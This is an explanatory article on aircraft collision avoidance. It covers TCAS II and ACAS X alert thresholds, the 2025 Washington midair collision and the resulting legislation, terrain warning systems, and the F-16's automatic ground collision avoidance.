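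If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, the unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches to the opposite direction.

This coordination works only if both crews obey their orders. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS II ordered one crew to climb, but the crew followed a controller's earlier instruction to descend. The other crew followed its own TCAS II order to descend, and the aircraft collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) states that reversing the second crew's order would have prevented the collision. Version 7.1 of TCAS II added logic for such reversals, and pilots must now follow a TCAS II order when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

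### Tau and the thresholds

The main measure of slack is called tau:

tau = distance between the aircraft ÷ closing speed

This is the same time to collision as in the wall example, but with two moving objects. A second value, vertical tau, is the difference in altitude divided by the speed at which that difference is shrinking. TCAS II gives an alert only when the aircraft are close in both range and altitude.

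Each test also has a fixed threshold for aircraft that approach slowly. The thresholds depend on the altitude of the aircraft carrying TCAS II. In this table, the first number in each pair is for the warning and the second for the order:

| Own altitude (feet) | Tau (seconds) | Fixed distance (nautical miles) | Fixed altitude difference (feet) | Target separation (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 20 / no order | 0.30 / no order | 850 / no order | – |
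| 1,000–2,350 | 25 / 15 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 850 / 600 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 / 20 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 850 / 600 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 / 25 | 0.75 / 0.55 | 850 / 600 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 / 30 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 850 / 600 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 / 35 | 1.30 / 1.10 | 850 / 700 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 / 35 | 1.30 / 1.10 | 1,200 / 800 | 700 |

Altitudes up to 2,350 feet are heights above the ground.

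Suppose two aircraft at 8,000 feet fly straight at each other with a closing speed of 600 knots, or one nautical mile every six seconds. The warning comes 40 seconds before they would collide, when they are about 6.7 nautical miles apart, and the order comes 25 seconds before, when they are about 4.2 nautical miles apart.

Suppose one aircraft is slowly overtaking the other at 60 knots. With tau alone, the warning would come at 0.67 miles and the order at 0.42 miles, or about 2,500 feet. At that distance a small turn by either pilot could use up the remaining time almost at once. The fixed distances therefore apply instead, so the warning comes no later than 0.75 miles and the order no later than 0.55 miles. In practice TCAS II blends the two tests into one smooth curve, so the alerts can come somewhat earlier. The problem with tau is clearest when two aircraft fly side by side, because their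 closing speed is zero and tau is infinite however close they are.

TCAS II also uses hysteresis. Two aircraft on parallel approaches, or cruising one above the other, can stay close to a warning threshold for minutes, and earlier versions repeated the warning for the same aircraft. Since version 7.0, TCAS II has applied stricter conditions for removing a warning in these slow encounters.

### Why sensitivity falls near the ground

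Aircraft intentionally fly close together around airports. A tau threshold of 48 seconds would trigger warnings about much of this ordinary traffic, so the thresholds shrink as an aircraft descends.

Shorter thresholds leave less time to escape. At 8,000 feet, the order comes 25 seconds before the closest point. The pilot takes five seconds to respond and then has 20 seconds to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The aircraft needs about three seconds to reach that rate, which reduces the height gained by about 40 feet, to about 460 feet. That exceeds the 350-foot target even if both aircraft started at the same altitude. At 2,000 feet, the order comes at 15 seconds, and the same climb gains only about 210 feet, short of the 300-foot target. The aircraft can reach 300 feet of separation only if they are already some distance apart vertically, the computer strengthens the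 order, or the other aircraft moves the opposite way.

Because descending near the ground is dangerous, TCAS II does not order a faster descent below 1,450 feet or any descent below 1,100 feet. Below about 1,000 feet it gives no orders at all, a restriction that applied in the collision near Washington in January 2025. This last limit is about 900 feet for a descending aircraft and 1,100 feet for a climbing one. Below about 500 feet, spoken warnings also stop. Ground and wind-shear warnings take priority over TCAS II at any height, much as terrain warnings took priority over the low-speed callout on flight 1549.

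### Nuisance orders and missed dangers

Most avoidance orders turn out to be unnecessary. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that more than 80 percent of the orders in radar records from busy US terminal areas came during normal operations. Suchy points out that such orders are unnecessary "only in hindsight".

Many of the recorded orders result from the thresholds in the table. In the United States, an aircraft flying by visual rules may pass 500 feet above or below one flying by instruments. Up to 20,000 feet, the fixed altitude threshold for an order is 600 feet, so two aircraft legally separated by 500 feet are already inside it. These encounters produced 51 percent of the recorded orders, and approaches to parallel runways produced another 12 percent.

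Straight-line prediction causes other nuisance orders. Suppose an aircraft at 8,000 feet is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and is cleared to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. When it is still 1,250 feet below, vertical tau is 25 seconds, and TCAS II has no information that the pilot is about to level off. If the aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, vertical tau is still 40 seconds when it reaches its assigned altitude. International guidance therefore recommends that pilots slow their climb to that rate for the last 2,000 feet. TCAS II can also delay an order to the level aircraft by up to five seconds, to give the other time to level off.

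A nuisance order may require no change. According to Suchy, about 55 percent of orders in US monitoring were to keep the existing vertical speed, and about 25 percent were to climb or descend. But an order usually startles the crew, and some pilots overreact and deviate by 650 feet or more, which can bring them closer to a third aircraft.

Some pilots responded to the order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" by increasing their rate of climb or descent, although the order always meant that they should reduce it. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off". The new order sometimes requires a larger reduction than necessary, but pilots are less likely to misunderstand it.

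Safety studies for the FAA estimated that TCAS II reduces near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number that would occur without it, even counting those it causes itself. This estimate assumes that crews follow the system's orders. TCAS II gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

The accident record is consistent with TCAS II preventing collisions but does not isolate its effect. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, find that the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners has fallen tenfold since 1970, while the hours flown have more than quadrupled. They credit better surveillance of air traffic as well as TCAS II.

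### ACAS X: thresholds computed from costs

Experts set the TCAS II thresholds by hand and then added many special rules for noisy sensors, slow pilots and unusual encounters. The rules affect one another, so changing one is laborious. Version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its developers specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer then works out which order to give and when.

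An early prototype shows the method. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, describe each moment of an encounter by five quantities, which together form its state:

| Quantity | Values the computer considers | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, in steps of 100 | 21 |
| Own vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, in steps of 250 | 21 |
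| Other aircraft's vertical speed | the same | 21 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 40 seconds, in steps of 1 | 41 |
| Current order and seconds until the pilot responds | no order, or one of six orders with a countdown | 23 |

Multiplying the last column gives about 8.7 million states.

The second component is the probabilities of what happens in the next second. Without an order, each aircraft's vertical speed changes at random, usually by only a few feet per second. After an order, the pilot waits five seconds and then obeys. TCAS II projects a single straight path, whereas this model covers many possible paths and gives more weight to the likely ones.

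The third ingredient is the list of penalties. A near mid-air collision carries a penalty of 1, a first order 0.01, strengthening an order 0.009 and reversing it 0.01. Each second without an order earns a reward of 0.0001, which encourages the system to end an order once the danger has passed. These numbers were chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". If only the first two penalties mattered, an order would be worthwhile whenever it lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point.

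The computer then uses dynamic programming, which starts at the end of the encounter and works backwards. At zero seconds, a state costs 1 if the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and nothing otherwise. One second earlier, the computer calculates the expected cost of each possible action:

cost of action a in state s = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × J(s′)

Here C is the immediate cost of the action, T is the probability that it leads to state s′ a second later, and J is the cost of the best action in that later state. The sum runs over all possible later states. The computer repeats this for two seconds before the closest point, then three, and so on up to 40. It doesn't have to list every possible path, because each step uses the results of the one before. The calculation took less than a minute on one processor core.

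The onboard computer only has to look up the expected cost of each action in the finished table. The cost of giving no order takes into account that the system can act a second later. The system gives an order when waiting has a higher expected cost than acting, and this threshold differs from state to state. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for ordering a descent, 0.013 for giving no order and 0.020 for ordering a climb, so the system ordered a descent, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart. In the same encounter, TCAS II ordered a climb, reversed it ten seconds later and left only 94 feet between the aircraft.

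The instruments do not give the exact state, so the system considers several possible states and weights the costs of each by its probability. If it acted only on the most likely state, it would ignore the remaining risk of a collision whenever the aircraft were probably safe.

Some of the resulting behaviour surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the table delays the order because it is not yet clear which aircraft will end up higher. An early order might send the pilot the wrong way and require a reversal.

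The prototype also gave no new order in the last five seconds. Its model assumed that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so an order that late could only add a penalty, even though a real pilot might respond in three seconds. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that a table built around one fixed response can become less safe when pilots deviate from it. The ACAS X developers therefore gave the model a range of response times.

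### Tuning the costs

Choosing the penalties still required human judgement. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. The first version reversed its orders nearly five times as often as TCAS II. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite. They also added a penalty that grows with the difference between the ordered vertical speed and the current one, so that the system would tend to give gentler orders.

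The developers compared the final version with TCAS II in two ways. For safety, they simulated millions of encounters generated from nine months of US radar data. For the number and type of orders, they replayed more than 100,000 encounters recorded in busy terminal areas. Holland and colleagues report these changes:

| Measure | ACAS X compared with TCAS II |
|---|---|
| Risk of a near mid-air collision | 59 percent lower |
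| Encounters with any order | 59 percent fewer |
| Disruptive orders | 28 percent fewer |
| Reversals | 65 percent fewer |
| Orders to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 53 percent fewer |
| Strengthened orders | 6 percent more |

The paper's text gives a smaller reduction in orders, 50 percent. Strengthened orders were more common with ACAS X because it starts with a gentle order and strengthens it if necessary, while TCAS II often starts with a strong order and weakens it later.

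In these simulations, 3.60 percent of the near collisions that would happen without any system remained with TCAS II, and 1.48 percent with ACAS X. These figures depend heavily on which encounters are simulated. A year earlier, Kochenderfer and colleagues reported about 9 percent for TCAS II and 4.8 percent for ACAS X. The comparison between the two systems is more reliable than either figure alone, but in both papers the people who simulated ACAS X had also helped design it.

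The 2012 version did worse than TCAS II in one situation, giving 38 percent more orders on approaches to parallel runways. The developers had not included such approaches in the model, so it did not account for aircraft normally flying close together there. They later built a separate table for these approaches. The crew selects which aircraft it applies to, and the ordinary table covers all other traffic.

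MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, lists four versions of the system, one each for airliners, large drones, small drones, and helicopters and air taxis. Deployment in 2026 is at an early stage at most. In August 2024 Suchy still listed ACAS X as "coming soon", with 2026 as the approximate date. Re-equipping a fleet of 30,000 aircraft takes years, so the airliner version can coordinate opposite manoeuvres with TCAS II, using the same messages.

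### Can people inspect the table?

Engineers can read a TCAS II rule and see why it produced an order, but an entry in the ACAS X table is only a number, which Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos concede is "not directly informative to a human". Regulators may therefore hesitate to approve the system. *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone, 2016) proposes a compromise for drones, which is to keep a simple set of rules that people already trust within a certain range of settings and let the computer choose only the settings.

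The developers of ACAS X reply that people can inspect the table's behaviour without reading its entries. They draw maps with time on one axis and altitude difference on the other, and colour each point by the order the system would give. These maps revealed the delay at equal altitudes and the absence of orders in the last five seconds. A large set of hand-written rules is not necessarily easier to understand.

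The table also lets analysts calculate the probability of a near collision from every state, which would be impractical for TCAS II. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos did this with dynamic programming again, and the calculation took eight seconds for all 8.7 million states. They estimate that ordinary simulation would take 17 years, even at one minute per state. Manufacturers also have less code to write, and so fewer chances to introduce errors, because they receive most of the logic ready-made in the table.

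The reliability of a check of every state depends on how accurately the model describes aircraft motion. The prototype was therefore tested on encounters built from radar data, in which aircraft moved differently from the model. The probability of a near collision was about 0.09 percent, against 1.13 percent for TCAS II, with almost the same number of alerts. A more cautious table, which assumed the worst of several levels of random motion, lowered the probability to 0.03 percent but raised the share of encounters with an alert from 93 to 96 percent. Multiplying the penalty for issuing an order by ten reduced that share to 83 percent and raised the probability of a near collision to 0.29 percent, still about a quarter of the TCAS II figure.

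These tests make errors in the motion model less worrying, but they cannot show whether the system's penalties are sensible. The version that reversed ten times in 21 seconds was applying its penalties correctly. The developers had to examine hundreds of individual encounters over the nine rounds to find behaviour that no pilot would accept.

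## The Washington midair collision of January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet, PSA Airlines flight 5342, carried TCAS II. The system warned the crew about 20 seconds before the collision but did not instruct them to climb, because TCAS II does not issue avoidance instructions to a descending aircraft less than 900 feet above the ground.

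The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river with a ceiling of 200 feet. The jet was approaching from the south when the controller asked its crew to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, whose approach crosses Route 4. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that a helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the correct path. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low because several small errors, each within its permitted tolerance, added up. The helicopter crew therefore believed they were below the ceiling.

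The FAA had not designed the helicopter routes to keep helicopters and airliners apart. Controllers relied mainly on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. About two minutes before the collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot reported the jet in sight and asked for visual separation. At that distance the jet was one of several lights near the horizon, and the NTSB concluded that he had probably picked out the wrong one.

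### A warning with no order to follow

The warning came 19.2 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.05 nautical miles apart. They were closing at nearly 200 knots, so the timing matches the 20-second threshold that TCAS II uses near the ground. The jet was at about 450 feet and turning to line up with the runway.

The words "traffic, traffic" don't indicate where to look. The first officer would have had to check the display and then search outside. The display would have shown an aircraft a mile ahead and 200 feet lower. For the first nine seconds, the helicopter was hard to tell apart from the city lights. It also hardly moved across the windscreen, because the two aircraft were on a collision course. Both pilots were busy, and the airline's manual forbade them to manoeuvre on a warning alone. They pulled back on the controls about one second before impact.

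Some PSA pilots did not know that the collision-avoidance system gives no orders near the ground. Only one of the five pilots investigators asked could correctly give the height at which orders stop, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). A pilot who doesn't know this height may take the absence of an order as a sign that the danger is passing.

A rough calculation suggests that an order to climb could have kept the two aircraft apart. With the 15-second threshold that applies just above 1,000 feet and the usual five-second response, the jet would have had ten seconds to stop descending and climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the helicopter had held its height, the jet would have passed about 250 feet above it, enough to avoid a near mid-air collision.

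### The controller's conflict alert

The control tower had a separate warning system that compares radar tracks. When it detects a possible conflict, it sounds an alarm and flashes a message on the controller's display. The alert began about 26 seconds before the collision. The controller was talking to another helicopter and responded about six seconds later.

FAA rules call for a safety alert in this situation. A controller should tell the pilots where the other aircraft is and, if possible, give them an instruction such as a turn or climb, ending with "immediately". The Washington controller instead asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch as he spoke, blocking the words "pass behind". The instructor pilot again said he had the aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved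 visual separation. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision.

The controller was working the airplane and helicopter positions together and was responsible for 12 aircraft. Alerts were also routine. In the half hour before the accident, an alert is audible during 18 of his transmissions, although some alerts lasted through several. Homendy cites a 2007 study of 607 such alerts at US facilities, which estimated that 81 to 87 percent were nuisance alerts. Controllers near airports did not respond to 44 percent of them.

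Three algorithms can trigger the alert. Some predict where the aircraft are going, while others use only their current positions. The alarm sounds the same whichever algorithm triggers it, so the controller has to work out how urgent each conflict is. The NTSB recommended alerts that differ with the severity of the conflict.

The controller's response may also have weakened the warning's effect on the jet's pilots. One second before "traffic, traffic" sounded, they could hear him ask the helicopter crew about "the C-R-J", the jet's type. A few seconds later they could hear him approve visual separation. If they were listening, these transmissions would have suggested that the helicopter crew had seen them and would keep clear.

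### Simulations with other equipment

NTSB investigators simulated the same encounter with different equipment. Some of it used Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its position and speed at least once a second, and one with ADS-B In receives such broadcasts. The helicopter was not broadcasting, but ground stations could have relayed its radar position to a jet with ADS-B In. Homendy and Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, report these results:

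| Simulated equipment | Result |
|---|---|
| Jet with ADS-B In and spoken traffic positions | Warnings 59 and 35 seconds before the collision |
| Traffic display on the helicopter pilots' tablets | Warning 48 seconds before the collision |
| Jet with ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X | Warning 8 seconds earlier than with TCAS II, but no order |
| Jet with ACAS Xa, modified to give orders down to 300 feet | Risk of a near mid-air collision more than 90 percent lower |
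| Helicopter with ACAS Xr, an unfinished version for helicopters, and jet with TCAS II | Risk more than 50 percent lower |

The first ADS-B In warning would have been "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending". The pilots could have looked in the right direction at once, with 40 more seconds to search than they had.

The tablet result shows that an early warning can still fail to reach anyone. The helicopter pilots would normally have strapped the tablets to their thighs, and other Army pilots told investigators that they rarely looked at theirs when flying low along these routes. The helmets could not receive sound from the tablets, and the cabin was too noisy for the pilots to hear it otherwise.

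The 300-foot setting was barely low enough. The jet was already at about 450 feet when its warning came, so a system that stopped giving orders at 500 feet would probably have given none either. The percentages apply only to this encounter and don't measure how many unnecessary orders the lower setting would cause on other approaches. The higher setting was meant to prevent those orders.

### Should avoidance orders stop at 900 feet?

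When engineers set the height for TCAS II, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger orders in aircraft that were landing. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so TCAS II can filter out many of these nuisance orders. But the NTSB notes that nobody adjusted the height afterwards.

Other reasons for the restriction remain. TCAS II does not account for a pilot's agreement to keep clear visually, so a close but intentional pass can trigger an order. Near the ground, the jet can usually escape only by climbing, which means abandoning the landing. Abandoning it adds to the controller's work and can bring the jet close to departing traffic. On the night of the accident, another airliner was taking off from runway 1, which crosses runway 33, when the warning sounded. Frequent nuisance orders could also make crews trust the system less.

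But the restriction removes the last stage during the part of the flight when helicopters and landing jets are most likely to meet. A jet on a normal approach at 130 knots takes about 50 seconds to descend from 900 to 300 feet, and the crew can get only a warning throughout that time.

The case for a lower height is stronger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. FAA studies that the NTSB cites found that ACAS Xa gave 65 percent fewer alerts overall and improved safety by 20 percent. It could therefore give some extra orders near the ground and still produce fewer alerts in total. The NTSB asked the FAA to first study whether lowering the height would be safe and, if so, to have the change made on all aircraft that must carry TCAS.

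Even a favourable answer would take years to have an effect. The technical standard for ACAS Xa dates from 2018, but no airline was using the system when the NTSB completed its report in January 2026. European regulators did not accept the standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment they could not certify in Europe.

### Years of close encounters

Helicopters and airplanes had been passing close to each other near the airport for years. The NTSB collected several counts, each with its own definition:

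| Data | What counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA radar tracks | Airplane within 1,000 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018 – February 2025 | 4,067, or 65.6 a month |
| FAA radar tracks | The same, within 500 feet | January 2018 – February 2025 | 348, or 5.6 a month |
| FAA risk-detection software | Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 390 a month |
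| Ground receivers | TCAS II orders within 10 nautical miles of the airport | April 2023 – March 2025 | About 15 a month |
| Airline pilots' reports | Close calls with helicopters, as judged by the pilots | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85, or about 18 a year |

The monthly averages from the radar tracks correspond to about 62 months of data, fewer than the period contains.

Many of these encounters broke no rule, because visual separation has no minimum distance and a pilot who could see the other aircraft was free to pass close to it. The counts still show how often safety depended on a pilot watching the right aircraft.

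The count of TCAS II orders also leaves out encounters at the collision site. Jets landing on runway 33 crossed Route 4 at around 300 feet, where TCAS II gives no orders. For the same reason, the crew did not receive an order, the system's last stage.

The FAA had most of this information but did not use it to track the risk. Before the accident, it had not used its radar tracks to count close encounters or to check whether helicopters stayed below the ceiling. On the northern part of Route 4, 260 of 523 flights went above the ceiling at some point. The FAA's software did flag individual encounters, but reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. They classified none of 874 reports from the area as a near mid-air collision. There was also no standard definition of "too close", which made it hard to compare airports or notice a trend.

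Other organisations had even less information. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, and its pilots' reporting system contained no reports of near misses in the area. Helicopter operators often never learned that one of their aircraft had triggered an order in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, in the same area as the later collision, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing that section of Route 4. They made further proposals in later years, but managers did not act on them. The FAA also refused to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, because it used that term for traffic on the ground. Every safe pass made visual separation seem more dependable to the people using it. An Army investigation released in October 2026 found "breakdowns across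 all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

### Recommendations and legislation

In March 2025 the FAA removed the section of Route 4 next to the airport from its charts. Controllers there may no longer rely solely on pilots to see and avoid each other, according to Salina Post's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026).

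The NTSB made 50 recommendations in January 2026. It asked the FAA to require ADS-B In, with audible alerts for the crew, wherever ADS-B Out is required. It also asked the FAA to require ACAS X on airliners, and called for a public database of close encounters based on an objective definition. The NTSB had argued for ADS-B In before, but in November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA replied that it would not pursue additional ADS-B requirements at that time.

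Congress then considered two competing bills. The Senate's ROTOR Act would require all aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out to carry ADS-B In as well by 31 December 2031. It passed the Senate unanimously in December 2025 but failed in the House in February 2026, after the Pentagon withdrew its support over costs and security. FOX 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* gives the House vote as 264 to 133 under a procedure that required two thirds, so one changed vote would have passed the bill.

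The House's own bill, the ALERT Act, covered more of the NTSB's recommendations, including ACAS X and helicopter routes. Its first version left the choice of collision-avoidance technology to FAA rulemaking, and Homendy and the pilots' union objected that it did not properly require ADS-B In. The House passed the bill 396 to 10 in April 2026. AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026) reports that the bill would require ADS-B In but allow portable receivers on private flights. The union wants the equipment built into the flight deck. The tablets in the Army helicopter went unheeded, which supports the union's argument.

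Homendy told a Senate committee that the crash "wouldn't have occurred" if the ROTOR Act had been law, according to Roll Call's *Panels unveil aviation safety text as House sets vote on Senate bill* (2026). The NTSB was more cautious in its written findings, concluding that better traffic information could have enabled the jet's crew to act earlier. ADS-B In adds earlier and clearer warnings but no instruction to manoeuvre, so the pilots would still have had to find the helicopter or contact the controller. Issuing an instruction at that height would require changing the collision-avoidance system itself.

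On 17 November 2026, House and Senate transportation leaders announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that they had not settled the rules for military aircraft. Those rules were still unsettled in early December, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*, so the agreement had not become law. The Army had planned to resume helicopter training flights near the airport that month but postponed them after lawmakers and the NTSB objected.

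## Aircraft near the ground: early warnings and last-moment recovery

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into a mountain, the sea or flat ground because they do not realise how close it is. The aviation industry calls this controlled flight into terrain. Terrain does not move, so a computer with a map and the aircraft's position can predict the collision well in advance. Airliners have systems that warn the crew about a minute before the predicted impact. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system that automatically pulls the aircraft up at the last moment.

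### Warnings a minute ahead

Older ground proximity warning systems sense only the ground directly below the aircraft, as Trombetta explains in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (2016), so they give little warning of a steep slope ahead. Their successors are called terrain awareness and warning systems (TAWS). Honeywell's version, the Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS), predicts the flight path from the aircraft's position, attitude, altitude and speed, and compares the path with stored databases of terrain, obstacles and runways, according to the company's *Mark V and Mark VII EGPWS Pilot's Guide* (2011).

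The system has a caution zone and a warning zone ahead of the aircraft. Honeywell's *MK V & MK VII EGPWS Pilot Guide* (2000) gives the usual timing. Terrain enters the caution zone about 60 seconds before a conflict, and the crew hears "caution terrain" every seven seconds. It enters the warning zone about 30 seconds before, and the crew hears "terrain, terrain, pull up", with "pull up" repeating until the terrain is out of the zone. At 250 knots, these times correspond to about 4.2 and 2.1 nautical miles. NBAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems* gives a wider range of 30 to 120 seconds for the two alerts together.

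The system does not move the controls. After a warning, the crew must disconnect the autopilot, set maximum thrust and pull up, under the procedure in IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to EGPWS guidance material*.

Since every flight has to approach the ground to land, the thresholds shrink near airports. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the FAA, gives the figures for light aircraft. A pilot should be able to fly as low as 500 feet above the terrain in cruise, or 250 feet near an airport, without interruption. Alerts should come early enough for the aircraft to clear the terrain by 200 feet in cruise or 100 feet near an airport. TAWS has a separate alert for an aircraft that is dangerously below the normal approach path, which usually slopes at 3°.

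### How much credit the warnings deserve

Warning systems have "virtually eliminated" controlled flight into terrain at large airlines, according to Mobility Engineering's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System for General Aviation Aircraft and UAVs* (2016). The article puts US deaths from these crashes at almost 100 a year and says the problem remains in general aviation, which is mostly private and light aircraft.

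The equipment probably explains much of the improvement, but over the same decades airlines also gained satellite navigation, more precise approaches and better crew training. In general aviation, LeClair and colleagues find the crash rate unacceptably high even among aircraft with terrain warnings. An airline cockpit has two pilots who have practised the response, while a private pilot may be alone, lost in cloud and unsure whether to believe the alarm.

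Crews do not respond to every alert. EGPWS records the 20 seconds before each alert and the 10 seconds after it, and analysts have used these recordings to check whether pilots reacted. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the response rate was highest for wind shear alerts.

A fighter pilot can black out in a hard turn as blood drains from the head, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that found such pilots incapacitated for 28 seconds in total. A pilot who blacked out just as a 30-second warning began would have about two seconds left to recover the aircraft.

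### The F-16's automatic recovery

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) was designed for such cases. Its designers ranked three requirements, which NASA's project manager sets out in slides (Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*):

1. Do no harm. The system may manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain not to make things worse.
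2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

The system's designers put preventing collisions last, after avoiding harmful or unnecessary interventions, so they accept that it will miss some dangers. For example, the computer switches itself off if it cannot confirm that its attitude data are correct, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*.

The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. It first scans the stored terrain ahead, divides it into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each band, which gives a simple profile of the ground. It then predicts the recovery path in stages: a short delay, a roll until the wings are level, a 5 g pull-up (in which lift is five times the aircraft's weight) and a climb. The prediction takes account of the aircraft's mass, configuration and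 available thrust, and allows for errors in the data. The computer starts the recovery at the last instant when this path still clears the terrain, and returns control to the pilot afterwards.

Slack is the time left before that instant. The F-16 test team called it available reaction time. Skoog argues that time is a better measure than distance because it accounts for the aircraft's dive angle, speed and performance.

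A simplified example shows why. Suppose that an aircraft dives at a constant 400 knots towards flat ground and needs one second to roll upright. The height it loses is

height lost = descent rate × delay + (speed² ÷ g) × ln[(n − cos γ) ÷ (n − 1)]

Here γ is the dive angle, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the load factor, which is 5 in a 5 g pull-up.

| Dive angle | Height lost, 5 g pull-up | Time to impact at that height, if nothing changes | Height lost, 2 g pull-up |
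|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 300 feet | 1.7 s | 650 feet |
| 30° | 800 feet | 2.4 s | 2,100 feet |
| 60° | 2,250 feet | 3.9 s | 6,300 feet |

As with the vehicle approaching the wall, no fixed distance or time to impact works in every case. A threshold of 1,500 feet, for example, is about two seconds too early in the 30° dive and too late to prevent a crash in the 60° dive. Available reaction time, by contrast, is zero at the last possible moment to recover in every row.

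### Thresholds from test pilots' judgement

The designers still had to find out how early a recovery could begin without pilots objecting. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team measured this. Test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated how anxious they had been at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

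From the results, the team derived what it called a nuisance budget, the window in which an automatic recovery has to begin. It starts when pilots no longer consider a recovery unnecessary and ends when the hardest possible recovery would only just clear the ground. The team defined a nuisance by time, whereas earlier projects had used height above the ground.

The pilots also cared how the aircraft recovered. A gentle pull-up seemed unnecessary to them because they could have waited longer and pulled harder. Lyons and colleagues conclude that an acceptable recovery must be both "aggressive" and "timely". They found that one equation could approximate the right timing for all aircraft, because the aggressive manoeuvre already reflects what each aircraft can do.

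Altunkaya and Özkol give a stricter, mathematical definition. They count a recovery as a nuisance unless the aircraft's closest approach to the terrain exactly equals a chosen buffer and at least one control command stays at its permitted maximum until then. By this definition, a recovery that clears the terrain by more than the buffer started too early.

The test flights had their own safety limits, separate from the system's threshold. The first runs left at least 4 seconds of available reaction time, and later runs lowered that minimum to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if the crew became uncomfortable.

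A method based on pilots' judgement can catch nuisance activations that a written standard misses. LeClair and colleagues report 53 test flights of an automatic recovery system on a light aircraft. Every activation complied with the TAWS rules on when a system must not alert, but the test pilots still judged some to be nuisances. The method's weakness is that it relies on a small group of experts who know a mountain is coming. An ordinary pilot who is tired or distracted might want the recovery to begin earlier.

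Auto GCAS does give pilots some early warning. As the aircraft nears the point of recovery, two arrowheads on the head-up display move towards each other until they meet. Test pilots said this helped them anticipate the recovery, but Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could also use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. A disoriented pilot can also start the automatic recovery by hand before the last moment.

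### Aircraft and pilots saved

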